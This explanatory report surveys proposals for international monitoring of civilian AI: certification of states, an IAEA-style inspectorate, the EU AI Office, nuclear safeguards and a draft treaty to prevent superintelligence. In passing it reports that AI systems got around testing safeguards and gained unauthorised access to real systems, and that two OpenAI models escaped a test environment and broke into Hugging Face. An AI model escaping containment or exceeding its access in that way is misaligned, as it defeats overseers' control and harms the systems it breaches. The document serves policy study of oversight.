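# International monitoring of civilian AI: who should run it, and its relation to a new international AI organisation

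## What it means to monitor civilian AI across borders

International monitoring of civilian AI means that a body working for more than one state regularly collects and assesses information about AI systems, the firms that build them and the governments that regulate them. Researchers have proposed versions of it since at least 2023, and in September 2026 a group of heads of government asked for something close to it. The proposals differ most over who should do the monitoring.

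*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) defines civilian AI as all AI except what a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as the military or intelligence services. This includes a bank's fraud filter and a hospital's scan reader as well as the large chatbots. Most of the argument is about a narrower class, frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to pose risks to public safety.

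In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack left out military and intelligence systems because they expected those to need a different kind of regulation. The longer proposal gives two more practical reasons: private firms were building nearly all the leading models (in 2022 US firms invested about $47 billion in AI, against roughly $3 billion from the US government), and arms control is slow and often fails. The line between civilian and military AI is not clean, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that it was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

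### Monitoring, verification, standards and enforcement

People often use these four words loosely, so an example helps. Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing scheme in which a firm needs permission to train any model that takes more than a set amount of computation, say 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. (The number was only an illustration, and they expected regulators to move it as algorithms improved.)

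Standard-setting includes choosing that threshold and deciding what a firm must tell its regulator before it starts. Monitoring is the routine work of continually gathering firms' notices and data centres' records and looking for anything new or odd. Verification checks a particular claim. If a firm declares that it will train a certain model on certain chips, an inspector finds out whether it did. Enforcement is the response if the firm lied. Its home state (the state with legal authority over it) might fine it or withdraw its licence, and other states might stop buying from it.

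The literature does not always use these categories. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) distinguishes between setting standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Its "monitoring compliance" includes audits, evaluations and issuing licences, so it covers verification and some of what a regulator would call enforcement.

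Monitoring, verification and enforcement are separate powers, and a body can have one without the next. An observer who reads published reports is monitoring, but cannot verify much without access. An inspector with full access may still have no power to punish. This is roughly the position of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. When it finds a violation, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, whose members decide how to respond.

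### The technology, the governments and the firms

The least intrusive kind of monitoring tracks what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and what goes wrong with them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new bodies, describes a Global AI Observatory that Mulgan and others proposed in 2023. Its staff would keep a database of incidents in a standard format and a registry of crucial AI systems, and would publish a yearly report. A ministry drafting a law could check the database to see whether a failure at home had already happened in other countries.

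Panels of this kind don't require firms to give outsiders access, which makes them easy to agree on but also limits them. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while people who study digital technologies often depend on data that companies restrict. The review credits this objection to Bak-Coleman and others.

Monitoring a government's regulation means checking whether a state has adequate rules and applies them. The best-known example is in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits states' systems for overseeing air safety and publishes how far each state complies. The states themselves oversee the airlines. Other governments use the findings. If the US Federal Aviation Administration concludes that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

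For AI, an auditor would collect material such as the text of the licensing law and evidence that the regulator can enforce it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, assesses states on eleven practical outcomes as well as on their laws. Trager and colleagues want a similar test for AI, leading to what they call jurisdictional certification, an international judgement that a state's rules and their enforcement meet an agreed standard.

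Firm-level monitoring examines developers and data centres directly. Under the licensing scheme above, the operator of a large data centre would have to account for every data-centre-quality chip it bought and report any customer training a frontier model. The home state's regulator could compare those records with the training runs that firms had declared, and revoke a licence if the two did not match. Testing the models themselves requires more access. Some tests need only the ability to enter a prompt and read the answer, but others need the model's internal parameters or the environment in which the firm trained it. Firms and some governments guard these closely, so this kind of monitoring carries the greatest risk of leakage, the spread of dangerous or commercially valuable knowledge through the monitoring process.

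Information about one target of monitoring can be evidence about another. Trager and colleagues suggest, for instance, that an international body could track where AI chips are and who owns them. An auditor who knows how much computing hardware is in a country can better judge whether its government is enforcing the rules.

### Why states might want this done internationally

A model's makers, its users and the people it harms can easily be in three different countries. Trager and colleagues give the examples of a chemical or biological agent designed with AI in one place and released in another, and of phishing campaigns that can reach people anywhere. A trained model is a digital file that thieves can copy, and running it takes far less computing power than creating it did, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may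 fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it.

By 2026 there were reported cases of this. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and published by the President of the Republic of Finland, pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

Harm that crosses borders gives each state a stake in how the others regulate, but that alone doesn't show the need for an international monitor. Trager and colleagues give a further reason, which is that even if every state set up a regulator, outsiders would not know whether the rules matched or whether anyone was applying them. A large state can deal with this in other ways. It can send its own assessors abroad, as the United States does in aviation alongside ICAO's audits. Or it can write strict rules for its own market and count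 on foreign firms to follow them everywhere, the "Brussels effect" that people usually associate with EU privacy law. Neither option is much use to a country whose market foreign firms could do without.

Governments also fear being undercut by laxer rules abroad. A government that expects lax rules to give its firms an edge has a reason to relax its own, and its competitors then have a reason to follow. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness. Firms under strict rules would also like their foreign rivals to face the same ones.

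Monitoring helps with one part of this problem, the worry about being the only one who complies. Guterres made a similar point about slowing AI development in September 2026, when he said that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

But reassurance that others are complying only persuades a government that would regulate if they did. A government that objects to the rules themselves has little use for monitoring. The US government has opposed international AI regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, answered that innovation depends on trust and that the right kind of regulation builds it. The two sides disagree about whether to have common rules at all, so better information about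 who follows them will not settle the dispute.

The most practical reason for a shared international monitor is cost. Trager and colleagues expect the United States and China to build capable regulators, but think it infeasible for smaller or less developed states to create and maintain one. A shared monitor would spare those states the expense of setting up a technical agency, updating it as standards change, and securing the sensitive data it would hold. This argument seems right and may even be understated, since Uuk notes criticism of the pace and resourcing of AI Act enforcement even in the EU.

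An outside inspector may also be easier to believe. When Hans Blix ran the IAEA, he compared its work to an elevator company's regular inspections. A sign saying that the building's owner had checked the elevator would be less credible.

Few small states have a frontier developer to inspect. In a count of significant machine-learning systems from 2022 that Trager and colleagues reproduce, the United States had 16, the United Kingdom 8 and China 3, and no other country had more than two. The distribution has surely changed since, but a small state's main worry is still likely to be a firm in another state's jurisdiction. A service that inspects firms only when their own government asks does not let the small state check that firm, so it would have to trust the certificate of the firm's home state.

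### Who would do it

As of December 2026, no global body can inspect an AI firm. International monitoring mostly covers the technology. A UN scientific panel presented a preliminary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in July, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), and a network of national institutes is working to make test methods comparable. Leaders are still calling for oversight of firms. A September call only urged UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. It had the support of 21 countries, not including the United States or China, when Stanciuc (2026) covered it in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. In late November, UN Secretary-General Guterres was still asking states to establish independent oversight, and he wanted a risk framework within a year,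 according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Trager and colleagues produced the most detailed early design for filling the gap. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify the states that meet them. Certified states would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified ones. The IAIO would monitor firms directly only as an optional service, examining a firm at the request of its home state, which would impose any penalty.

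This leaves open whether such a service should be part of the organisation that writes the standards, be part of another body, or not exist at all. There are four main positions.

Trager and colleagues would keep monitoring inside the new international AI organisation. The staff who know the standards best would check firms for any state that wanted help, and many states would share the cost of one technical team.

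Others want an inspectorate, a separate body whose main task is to verify compliance, with rights of access to do so. They argue that checking firms is too important, and too different from writing rules, to be an optional extra.

A third camp sees no need for a new international body. It would rely on private evaluators and on AI safety institutes, which are government-backed technical bodies that test models. Six governments and ten companies took a similar position in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They left oversight with national authorities, backed by independent third-party evaluation, and looked to existing networks to make results comparable between countries.

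The last option is to give the job to an existing organisation, such as the UN or the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founders signed its agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. This would spare states from negotiating a new institution. The review of institutional proposals points out that they have become less inclined to do so in recent years. They would still have to agree to give the existing organisation powers of inspection.

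## One organisation that certifies states and monitors firms for them

The idea of an International AI Organization is older than the 2023 proposal. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) suggested a body with almost the same name, where governments, companies and academics could work out common rules. It would begin as an informal body, hosted by a neutral country, and publish non-binding recommendations and standards. Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected violations to be tempting and hard to detect, and thought strong collective oversight would probably become necessary eventually. But they judged that states would not hand over such powers while still disagreeing about what to regulate. They also thought an existing body, such as the OECD's AI observatory or UNESCO, might take the role.

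Trager and colleagues wanted to move faster, with states agreeing on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. They thought this was possible because the organisation would have no power to punish anyone, so states would not need a treaty to give it that power. Members would instead rely on trade, writing its certificates into their own import and export laws.

### Standards, certificates and trade

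The organisation would start by working with national regulators to write minimum standards for data centres, AI firms and the regulators themselves. Each state would then turn the standards into law in whatever way suited it.

Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which the law creates three kinds of licence. A firm that trains large models needs the first to operate, and gets it by showing that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past. It needs the second for each frontier model. To get it, the firm tells the regulator in advance what data, training procedure and hardware it plans to use, and either the firm or an outside evaluator assesses the risks. The third is for operators of large data centres, who can lose it by renting computing power to an unlicensed developer.

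Alongside the 2023 threshold of 10²⁴ operations for a model, Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 1,000 data-centre-quality chips for a data centre, again only as an example. The two thresholds are fairly consistent. A leading AI chip of that year could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so 1,000 such chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month.

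Two laws have since set higher thresholds, though neither requires data centres to be licensed. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶, a hundred times the 2023 figure, which would take the same thousand chips about eight years.

A high threshold spares smaller developers the paperwork, but it becomes less effective over time. Ho and colleagues reported in 2023 that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. Three years of that trend would cut the cost to about a thirtieth. If the threshold doesn't change, more and more models that would have been frontier models in 2023 will fall below it.

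Under the import ban, certified states would accept a product only if any AI used to develop it was trained in a certified state. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified states.

Ho and colleagues described a similar organisation, which would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They listed getting states to take part among its main challenges, but left the problem open. Trade bans are one answer, and Trager and colleagues would even make them a requirement for certification. Normally a government has to find the political will to punish a violator, and each government hopes that another will do it. Once the ban is in domestic law, uncertified states are cut off by default, and a government that wants to spare one has to change the law.

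Some evidence supports relying on trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. They also think the bans would probably survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization, where judges would ask how important the aim was, how much the ban contributed to it and whether a less restrictive measure was available.

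But the import rule would be much harder to apply than a ban on an airline, because a plane has a flag and a registration number, while a customs officer can't see which model helped to write the software in a washing machine. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect that export-control systems would have to develop further.

The other difficulty is who joins. In their shorter summary, Trager and colleagues suggest that a few major players could start the organisation and that their trade rules would draw in the rest. This works if the founders include the states whose models and chips other countries want. American companies build most of the leading models, and the US government opposes international AI regulation. Without the United States, the founders would have to ban products that their own firms depend on, or write an exemption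 so large that the certificate would mean little. Even an organisation that began with every large market could fall apart because, as Trager and colleagues warn, one key state's exit might lead others to leave.

### Monitoring as a service

A state can earn its certificate by building a capable regulator of its own. If it can't, or would rather not, it can ask the organisation to monitor its firms.

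The organisation's staff would then do the technical work of a national agency and leave any penalty to the home state. Trager and colleagues add that a state using the service complies fully only if its own enforcement is credibly linked to the findings, so that it deals with violations promptly.

A state that relied on the organisation for monitoring would not have to found, update and secure its own agency, though Trager and colleagues do not estimate how much it would save. They also suggest that the organisation could certify such a state more cheaply, presumably because it would already know how good the monitoring was. (It would then be judging a system that included its own staff, a conflict of interest that critics of the design discuss.) The state could also enter the international market sooner, because it would not have to wait years for a new regulator to become effective.

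The argument from economies of scale is that one team can serve many states. Inspectors who have worked out how to check training records in one country can use the same tools in another, and firms in different countries face similar tests. This seems right, but the savings depend on how many states use the service. Trager and colleagues expect the states with the most advanced firms to do their own monitoring, and few other states have a frontier developer. Large data centres are found in more countries, so the service might spend most of its time on them.

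Trager and colleagues deliberately left oversight of the leading firms to their own governments, because they thought leakage would be likely if an international body scrutinised the most advanced developers. They describe the domestic regulator as a "firewall". Under this arrangement, the service would never cover the companies whose models other countries worry about most.

Two optional additions would give the organisation more reach. One is a registry that tracks AI chips by unique identifier, much as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material. A registry would make it harder to hide a data centre, or to evade the licensing thresholds by splitting a training run between several sites so that each stays below the limit.

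The other addition would make monitoring a condition of trade. Certified states could refuse to sell chips to a country, or to buy its AI products, unless it let the organisation or a leading state monitor its firms. Trager and colleagues expect this to be controversial, because it extends one state's law into another's territory. They also worry that it would devalue the certificate, since a certified state that still had to admit foreign monitors before it could buy chips would see little benefit in certification. But without this condition, the design has no way to place an international monitor in a firm whose government objects.

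### An invented example

Suppose Veldia, an imaginary country of four million people, has one frontier developer and two data centres. The larger has 4,000 AI chips and the smaller has 1,500, so both need licences under the 2023 thresholds. Parliament has passed the licensing law, but nobody in the government knows how to check a training run. The digital ministry asks the organisation for help and gives the organisation's inspectors legal access to the three sites.

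The developer has declared one model and says that training it will take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, on 2,000 chips in the larger data centre, over a month. Using the same assumptions as above, the inspectors calculate that this many chips would perform about that many operations in a month. The data centre's logs match the declaration.

At the smaller data centre, the operator's records show that a subsidiary of the developer rented 1,200 chips for 50 days. That is enough for another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the licensing threshold. Neither the developer nor the operator reported it. After checking the logs and questioning the engineers, the inspectors conclude that the developer trained a second model without a licence, and send this finding to the ministry.

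The inspectors have no power to fine, so the ministry fines the developer for the unlicensed model and the operator for failing to report a customer who was training one. It also forbids the developer to release the model until an outside evaluator has tested it. Meanwhile, the organisation's certification staff review Veldia as a whole, checking whether its law meets the standard and whether the ministry acted on the finding in good time. Veldia meets both conditions, so it gets its certificate, the developer can sell abroad, and both data centres can go on buying chips.

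This could go worse if the developer is Veldia's largest taxpayer and threatens to leave, because the ministry would then have a strong reason not to act on the finding. The organisation could respond only by withholding the certificate, which would hurt every Veldian exporter that uses Veldian AI because of what one company did. The size of that penalty makes it frightening, but it might also make the organisation hesitate to use it, especially over a first offence.

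Veldia could also stop asking for the service, but it would then have to show that its own regulator could do the work, which it plainly couldn't. Although the monitoring is formally voluntary, a state without its own regulator would find it hard to refuse if it wanted to trade.

### How aviation, shipping and finance check on governments

Trager and colleagues based their design mainly on three organisations that audit states and leave punishment to others. ICAO's auditors examine eight areas of a country's aviation oversight. Five concern its rules, such as legislation and operating instructions, and three concern practice, such as licensing and the handling of known safety problems. ICAO can also demand information from a government about particular parts of its system. If the auditors doubt that a state can properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, they can declare a "significant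 safety concern".

Audited states may then receive help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and three other countries donated courses. Other governments decide how much weight to give the standards at their own borders. China, for instance, recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum.

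The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, audits its member states in a similar way and has no enforcement powers. The pressure to comply comes from port authorities, which can turn away or detain ships from a state that has fallen short on key standards. Ships from other countries may also face costly inspections and delays if they have called at that state's ports. Many of the states that register ships leave the technical surveys to classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register that are a rough equivalent of the proposed monitoring service.

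The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on peer review. Assessors from FATF, one of its nine regional partner bodies, the IMF or the World Bank visit a country and grade its laws and its results separately. Under the stricter follow-up rules in FATF (2022), each country in the new round gets a short list of priority actions and three years to complete them. If it fails to do so, FATF sends a high-level mission to judge whether the government is serious, and issues a public statement. Countries with weak controls can end up on FATF's "grey" or "black" list, which banks and investors consult.

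### Whether the audits worked

In support of their design, Trager and colleagues point out that the number of civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though far more people were flying. They also note that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012.

The aviation comparison is weak because it uses only two years, one of them in the middle of a world war, and figures can vary widely from one year to the next. The Aviation Safety Network counted 20 fatal airliner accidents in 2019, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Data Show 2019 Was 7th Safest Year in Commercial Aviation* (2020). It had counted only 10 in 2017.

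A raw count also understates how much safer flying has become. In 2019 there was one fatal accident for almost every two million flights. Harro Ranter, the network's chief executive, calculated that at the accident rate of 2000 there would have been 65 fatal accidents in 2019, as Aviation24.be reported. It is hard to know how much of this improvement to credit to ICAO, and in particular to its audits.

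ICAO began its universal safety audits only in 1999, so they can't explain anything that happened in the preceding 55 years. Cirium's *Flying safer than ever* reports that about 1,000 passengers a year typically died in accidents before 2000. The yearly average then fell to about 680 in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and 137 in the five years to 2024. This fall is consistent with audits working, but airlines were also fitting better terrain-warning systems in those years, and manufacturers were replacing older aircraft with safer ones. ICAO's technical standards may also have helped, with or without audits. A better test would be whether accident rates fell faster in countries with poor audit results than in similar countries that auditors had not yet visited.

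FATF's figures are more useful, partly because they are less flattering. The rise from 36% to 76% covers only laws and regulations. FATF had evaluated 120 of 205 jurisdictions when it compiled the report, and the 2012 figure predates the current round of evaluations, so the two percentages may not be strictly comparable. FATF credits the increase to its own reviews, which is plausible because governments knew what the assessors would look for and passed laws to match.

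The grades for results are much worse. Of the 120 jurisdictions, 97% had low or moderate effectiveness at preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. Only 10% supervised the firms concerned effectively. About half had adequate laws on revealing the true owners of shell companies, and 9% were applying them with substantial success. FATF itself complains of a "tick box" approach.

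The same pattern appears in Europe. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's body for evaluating controls on money laundering, found excellent results on legislation in 2022 but only moderate effectiveness overall, according to eucrim's *MONEYVAL Annual Report for 2022*. Supervision, compliance by private firms and convictions were particularly weak.

There is better evidence that the threat of being listed changes behaviour. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in a 2019 study that countries on FATF's list of non-compliers adopted laws against terrorist financing sooner than unlisted countries. This supports the use of market pressure, but again the outcome is a law, which doesn't show whether less money reached terrorists.

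For AI, this record suggests that certification would get licensing laws passed but might do little about enforcement, so certification alone looks inadequate. The record is a rather good argument for the monitoring service, which would supervise firms on governments' behalf, a task most governments did badly under FATF. Trager and colleagues present the service as an option for states short of money, but the evidence from finance suggests that many better-off states would need it too.

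### The EU's pooled regulator

The EU's 27 member states already have something like this, having handed supervision of general-purpose AI models to the European Commission and its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers over the companies that provide these models took effect on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the main ones. The AI Office can demand technical documents and other information, require access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to correct a problem. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

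The Commission can go further. Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office took a more modest first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to several providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on other firms' models, and confidential reports from whistleblowers.

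These channels matter because a regulator can't ask about something it has never heard of. In July, shortly before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, 高 writes. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

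The EU's experience supports the argument that a shared regulator saves states trouble. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be their contact point for AI supervision, although the deadline was the previous August. Naming an office takes far less expertise than testing a model, and most of these governments are rich by world standards. If they are this slow, a poorer country building a technical agency from nothing would probably take much longer.

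In other ways the AI Office is quite unlike the service that Trager and colleagues describe. It doesn't need a request from a firm's home state to act, and the Commission imposes the fines itself. Its powers also cover companies based outside the EU that supply models to the European market. Estonia, which has no frontier developer, therefore has a share in a regulator that can demand documents from OpenAI. The International AI Organization could do that only if the United States asked it to.

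Estonia has this because it belongs to a union with a common legislature, a common court and a market that AI companies are reluctant to leave. A group of small states elsewhere could copy the AI Office's technical methods fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble getting a foreign developer to respond to its requests.

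## A separate international inspectorate

Advocates of an international inspectorate, usually called an "IAEA for AI", would rely on a treaty to give inspectors access. Each member state would agree in advance to admit inspectors and would pass laws requiring its companies to admit them too. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand documents from OpenAI because OpenAI wants to sell in Europe.

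Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, were among the first to propose a separate international inspectorate. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than a human-level general system. The agency would have authority over every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. Its staff could inspect systems, demand audits, test compliance with safety standards and limit how widely a company deployed a model. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this practical, and that companies could start following parts of the regime voluntarily. They wanted the agency to focus on risks to humanity's survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

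They wanted no licences or audits for models well below the threshold, which in their view included the systems of 2023, so the plan would have placed no burden on anything OpenAI was then selling. The plan was also only a sketch that did not specify which states would join, how they would vote, or what would happen to a country that refused an inspector.

The case for a separate inspectorate begins with the weaknesses of certification. An auditor who visits a ministry every few years may take a long time to notice that it supervises its firms badly, as most governments did under FATF, while an inspector at a data centre might notice on the first day. Certification also leaves supervision of the leading developers to their home states, and the United States and China have little reason to trust each other's accounts of what their developers are doing.

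A treaty that promises access also makes refusing inspectors a visible breach, so other states can respond before they know what the government was hiding. If monitoring is voluntary, a government that never invites inspectors has done nothing wrong, and outsiders learn nothing from its silence.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks to make sure civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The agency dates from 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 greatly strengthened its role. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards, partly in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

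The process starts with a declaration, in which a facility must report the type, amount, form and location of its nuclear material, and any changes since the last report (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). IAEA staff then check the facility's accounts. If a plant began the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 200 kg and shipped 180 kg, it should now hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure only 519 kg, the missing kilogram could be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so one such gap proves little, but the same gap every year would be alarming.

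Between visits, the inspectors rely on seals and cameras. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), they can request a special inspection, in addition to routine ones, if the information they have is not good enough. They also study satellite images and take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a wall, which a laboratory can test for traces of material that the plant should not have.

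Krawec sorts all this into three streams: what the state reports, what the IAEA's staff collect in the field, and everything else, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. About once a year, analysts compare the three and judge whether the state has met its obligations. To hide a programme, a government has to keep all three streams consistent with each other.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a very small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked for a special inspection of two more sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called for cooperation but imposed no sanctions. A direct deal with the United States did more, freezing North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea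 then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

In that case the inspectors caught a false declaration within a year, but enforcement was weak. Sites that a state has never declared are harder to find. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), inspectors relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to uncover Iraq's covert programme in 1991 and, later, Iran's nuclear work. The IAEA has since offered states an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it is voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the most worrying states can therefore decline the most intrusive inspections.

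### From joint tests to data-centre audits

The most detailed plan for an AI version comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Trager and colleagues' organisation would mostly certify states, whereas Belfield's International AI Agency would check firms and computing facilities directly, though Belfield regards this as a difference of degree. Like the IAEA, it would have two aims, to spread the technology's benefits and to keep its development safe. The first gives countries without a frontier developer a reason to join. (The IAEA has 178 of the UN's 193 members, most of which have no nuclear power plant.)

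Belfield would build the agency in five phases. In the first, national AI safety institutes were to test the new models of 2025 and share the results. In the second, the institutes would set up secure channels for sensitive information, such as the date on which a company plans to start a training run. They would also agree on how to carry out each kind of test, and these methods would in effect become standards once several regulators followed them. In the third, governments would use the international AI summits to agree on how much risk is too much and what a company must do as the risk rises.

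Monitoring would begin only in the fourth phase. At first, the inspectorate would mostly read documents to check whether each company has published the safety policy it promised, and whether independent auditors agree that the company has reached the level of security its policy requires for a given kind of model. Remote checks would come later. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. The auditor cannot see what a chip is computing, but a chip that does not return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

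The fifth phase is a trial of physical inspections in only the largest data centres. Inspectors might pick chips or racks at random and check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. Belfield keeps the task this narrow because firms fear exposing their trade secrets. For the same reason, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

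To give countries a reason to comply, Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. The agreement would affect fewer than one in 400,000 chips. A buyer could not escape it for long by stockpiling, because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive. The chip supply should also be easier to control than nuclear supplies, because many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

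By December 2026 governments had completed much of the first two phases and little of the third. At Seoul in 2024 they had promised to work towards common risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. That summit ended without common thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign even its general declaration.

The history of the IAEA suggests that an international AI inspectorate could be slow to develop. The IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding, by Belfield's count. At that speed, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have its inspection rules in 2040. Belfield takes this history as encouragement to start small, but also thinks that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading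 model of 2023. If that forecast is right, an agency that developed as slowly as the IAEA would be far too late.

China would probably not be a member. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, because of the general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to export controls on chips, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could still make its members' regulation more consistent. But it could not tell the US and China much about each other's training runs, which is the job that most obviously calls for outside inspectors.

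### Which nuclear tools would work on AI

Krawec examines which of 24 tools used by the IAEA could have an AI counterpart, without taking a side on whether to build an IAEA for AI. The easiest to copy is a database of public information. The IAEA's software searches the web for news, scientific papers, photographs and social media posts about nuclear activity, and adds new entries twice a day. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking them. An AI version could track model releases, patents and hardware shipments. Krawec considers this highly feasible because researchers could build it without the consent of any company or government.

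Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for instance about exports of uranium ore. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing a new model's capabilities and risks. They could add cases of misuse or the results of safety tests, but such reporting depends on their goodwill.

Nuclear accounting is based on an itemised inventory. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of all the chips, servers and other hardware in a data centre. Krawec thinks the idea is sound but gives it a low rating because no existing body can compel anyone to hand over the list. This shouldn't worry supporters of an inspectorate, since their treaty is meant to create such a body.

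Belfield argues that although a trained AI model may be intangible, training one takes huge, expensive and visible equipment. The argument is a reply to the common objection that inspectors cannot count or weigh software as they do uranium. In one respect chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because they can be counted one by one and leave no residue in pipes. But an inspector learns less from a count of chips, because the same chips can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, whereas highly enriched uranium has few innocent uses.

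So inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. AI training leaves no radioactive dust for them to detect, but electricity use may be a partial substitute. *AI needs trust*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions early results suggesting that patterns in power use can help distinguish AI training from other computing.

Judging what a finished model can do is harder still. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect, but that they would need to be as capable to check what an AI system can do. A tester who fails to get a model to design a pathogen has not shown that the model can't do it. An inspectorate would therefore probably do best at enforcing rules about chips and training runs, though someone would have to keep lowering the thresholds.

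### An inspectorate to prevent superintelligence

The most demanding design so far is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council. Below the council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the restrictions and checks.

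Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need the coalition's approval and have to accept monitoring. Trager and colleagues used 10²⁴ as an example of the threshold above which a firm should need a licence, so this plan would ban training runs that theirs would allow under licence.

Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster of more than 16 leading chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²². A small group could therefore break the 10²² limit in secret, but would find it very hard to break the 10²⁴ limit.

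Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, while engineers worked on tamper-resistant monitoring devices that might reduce the need for visits. The coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify, and would look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers.

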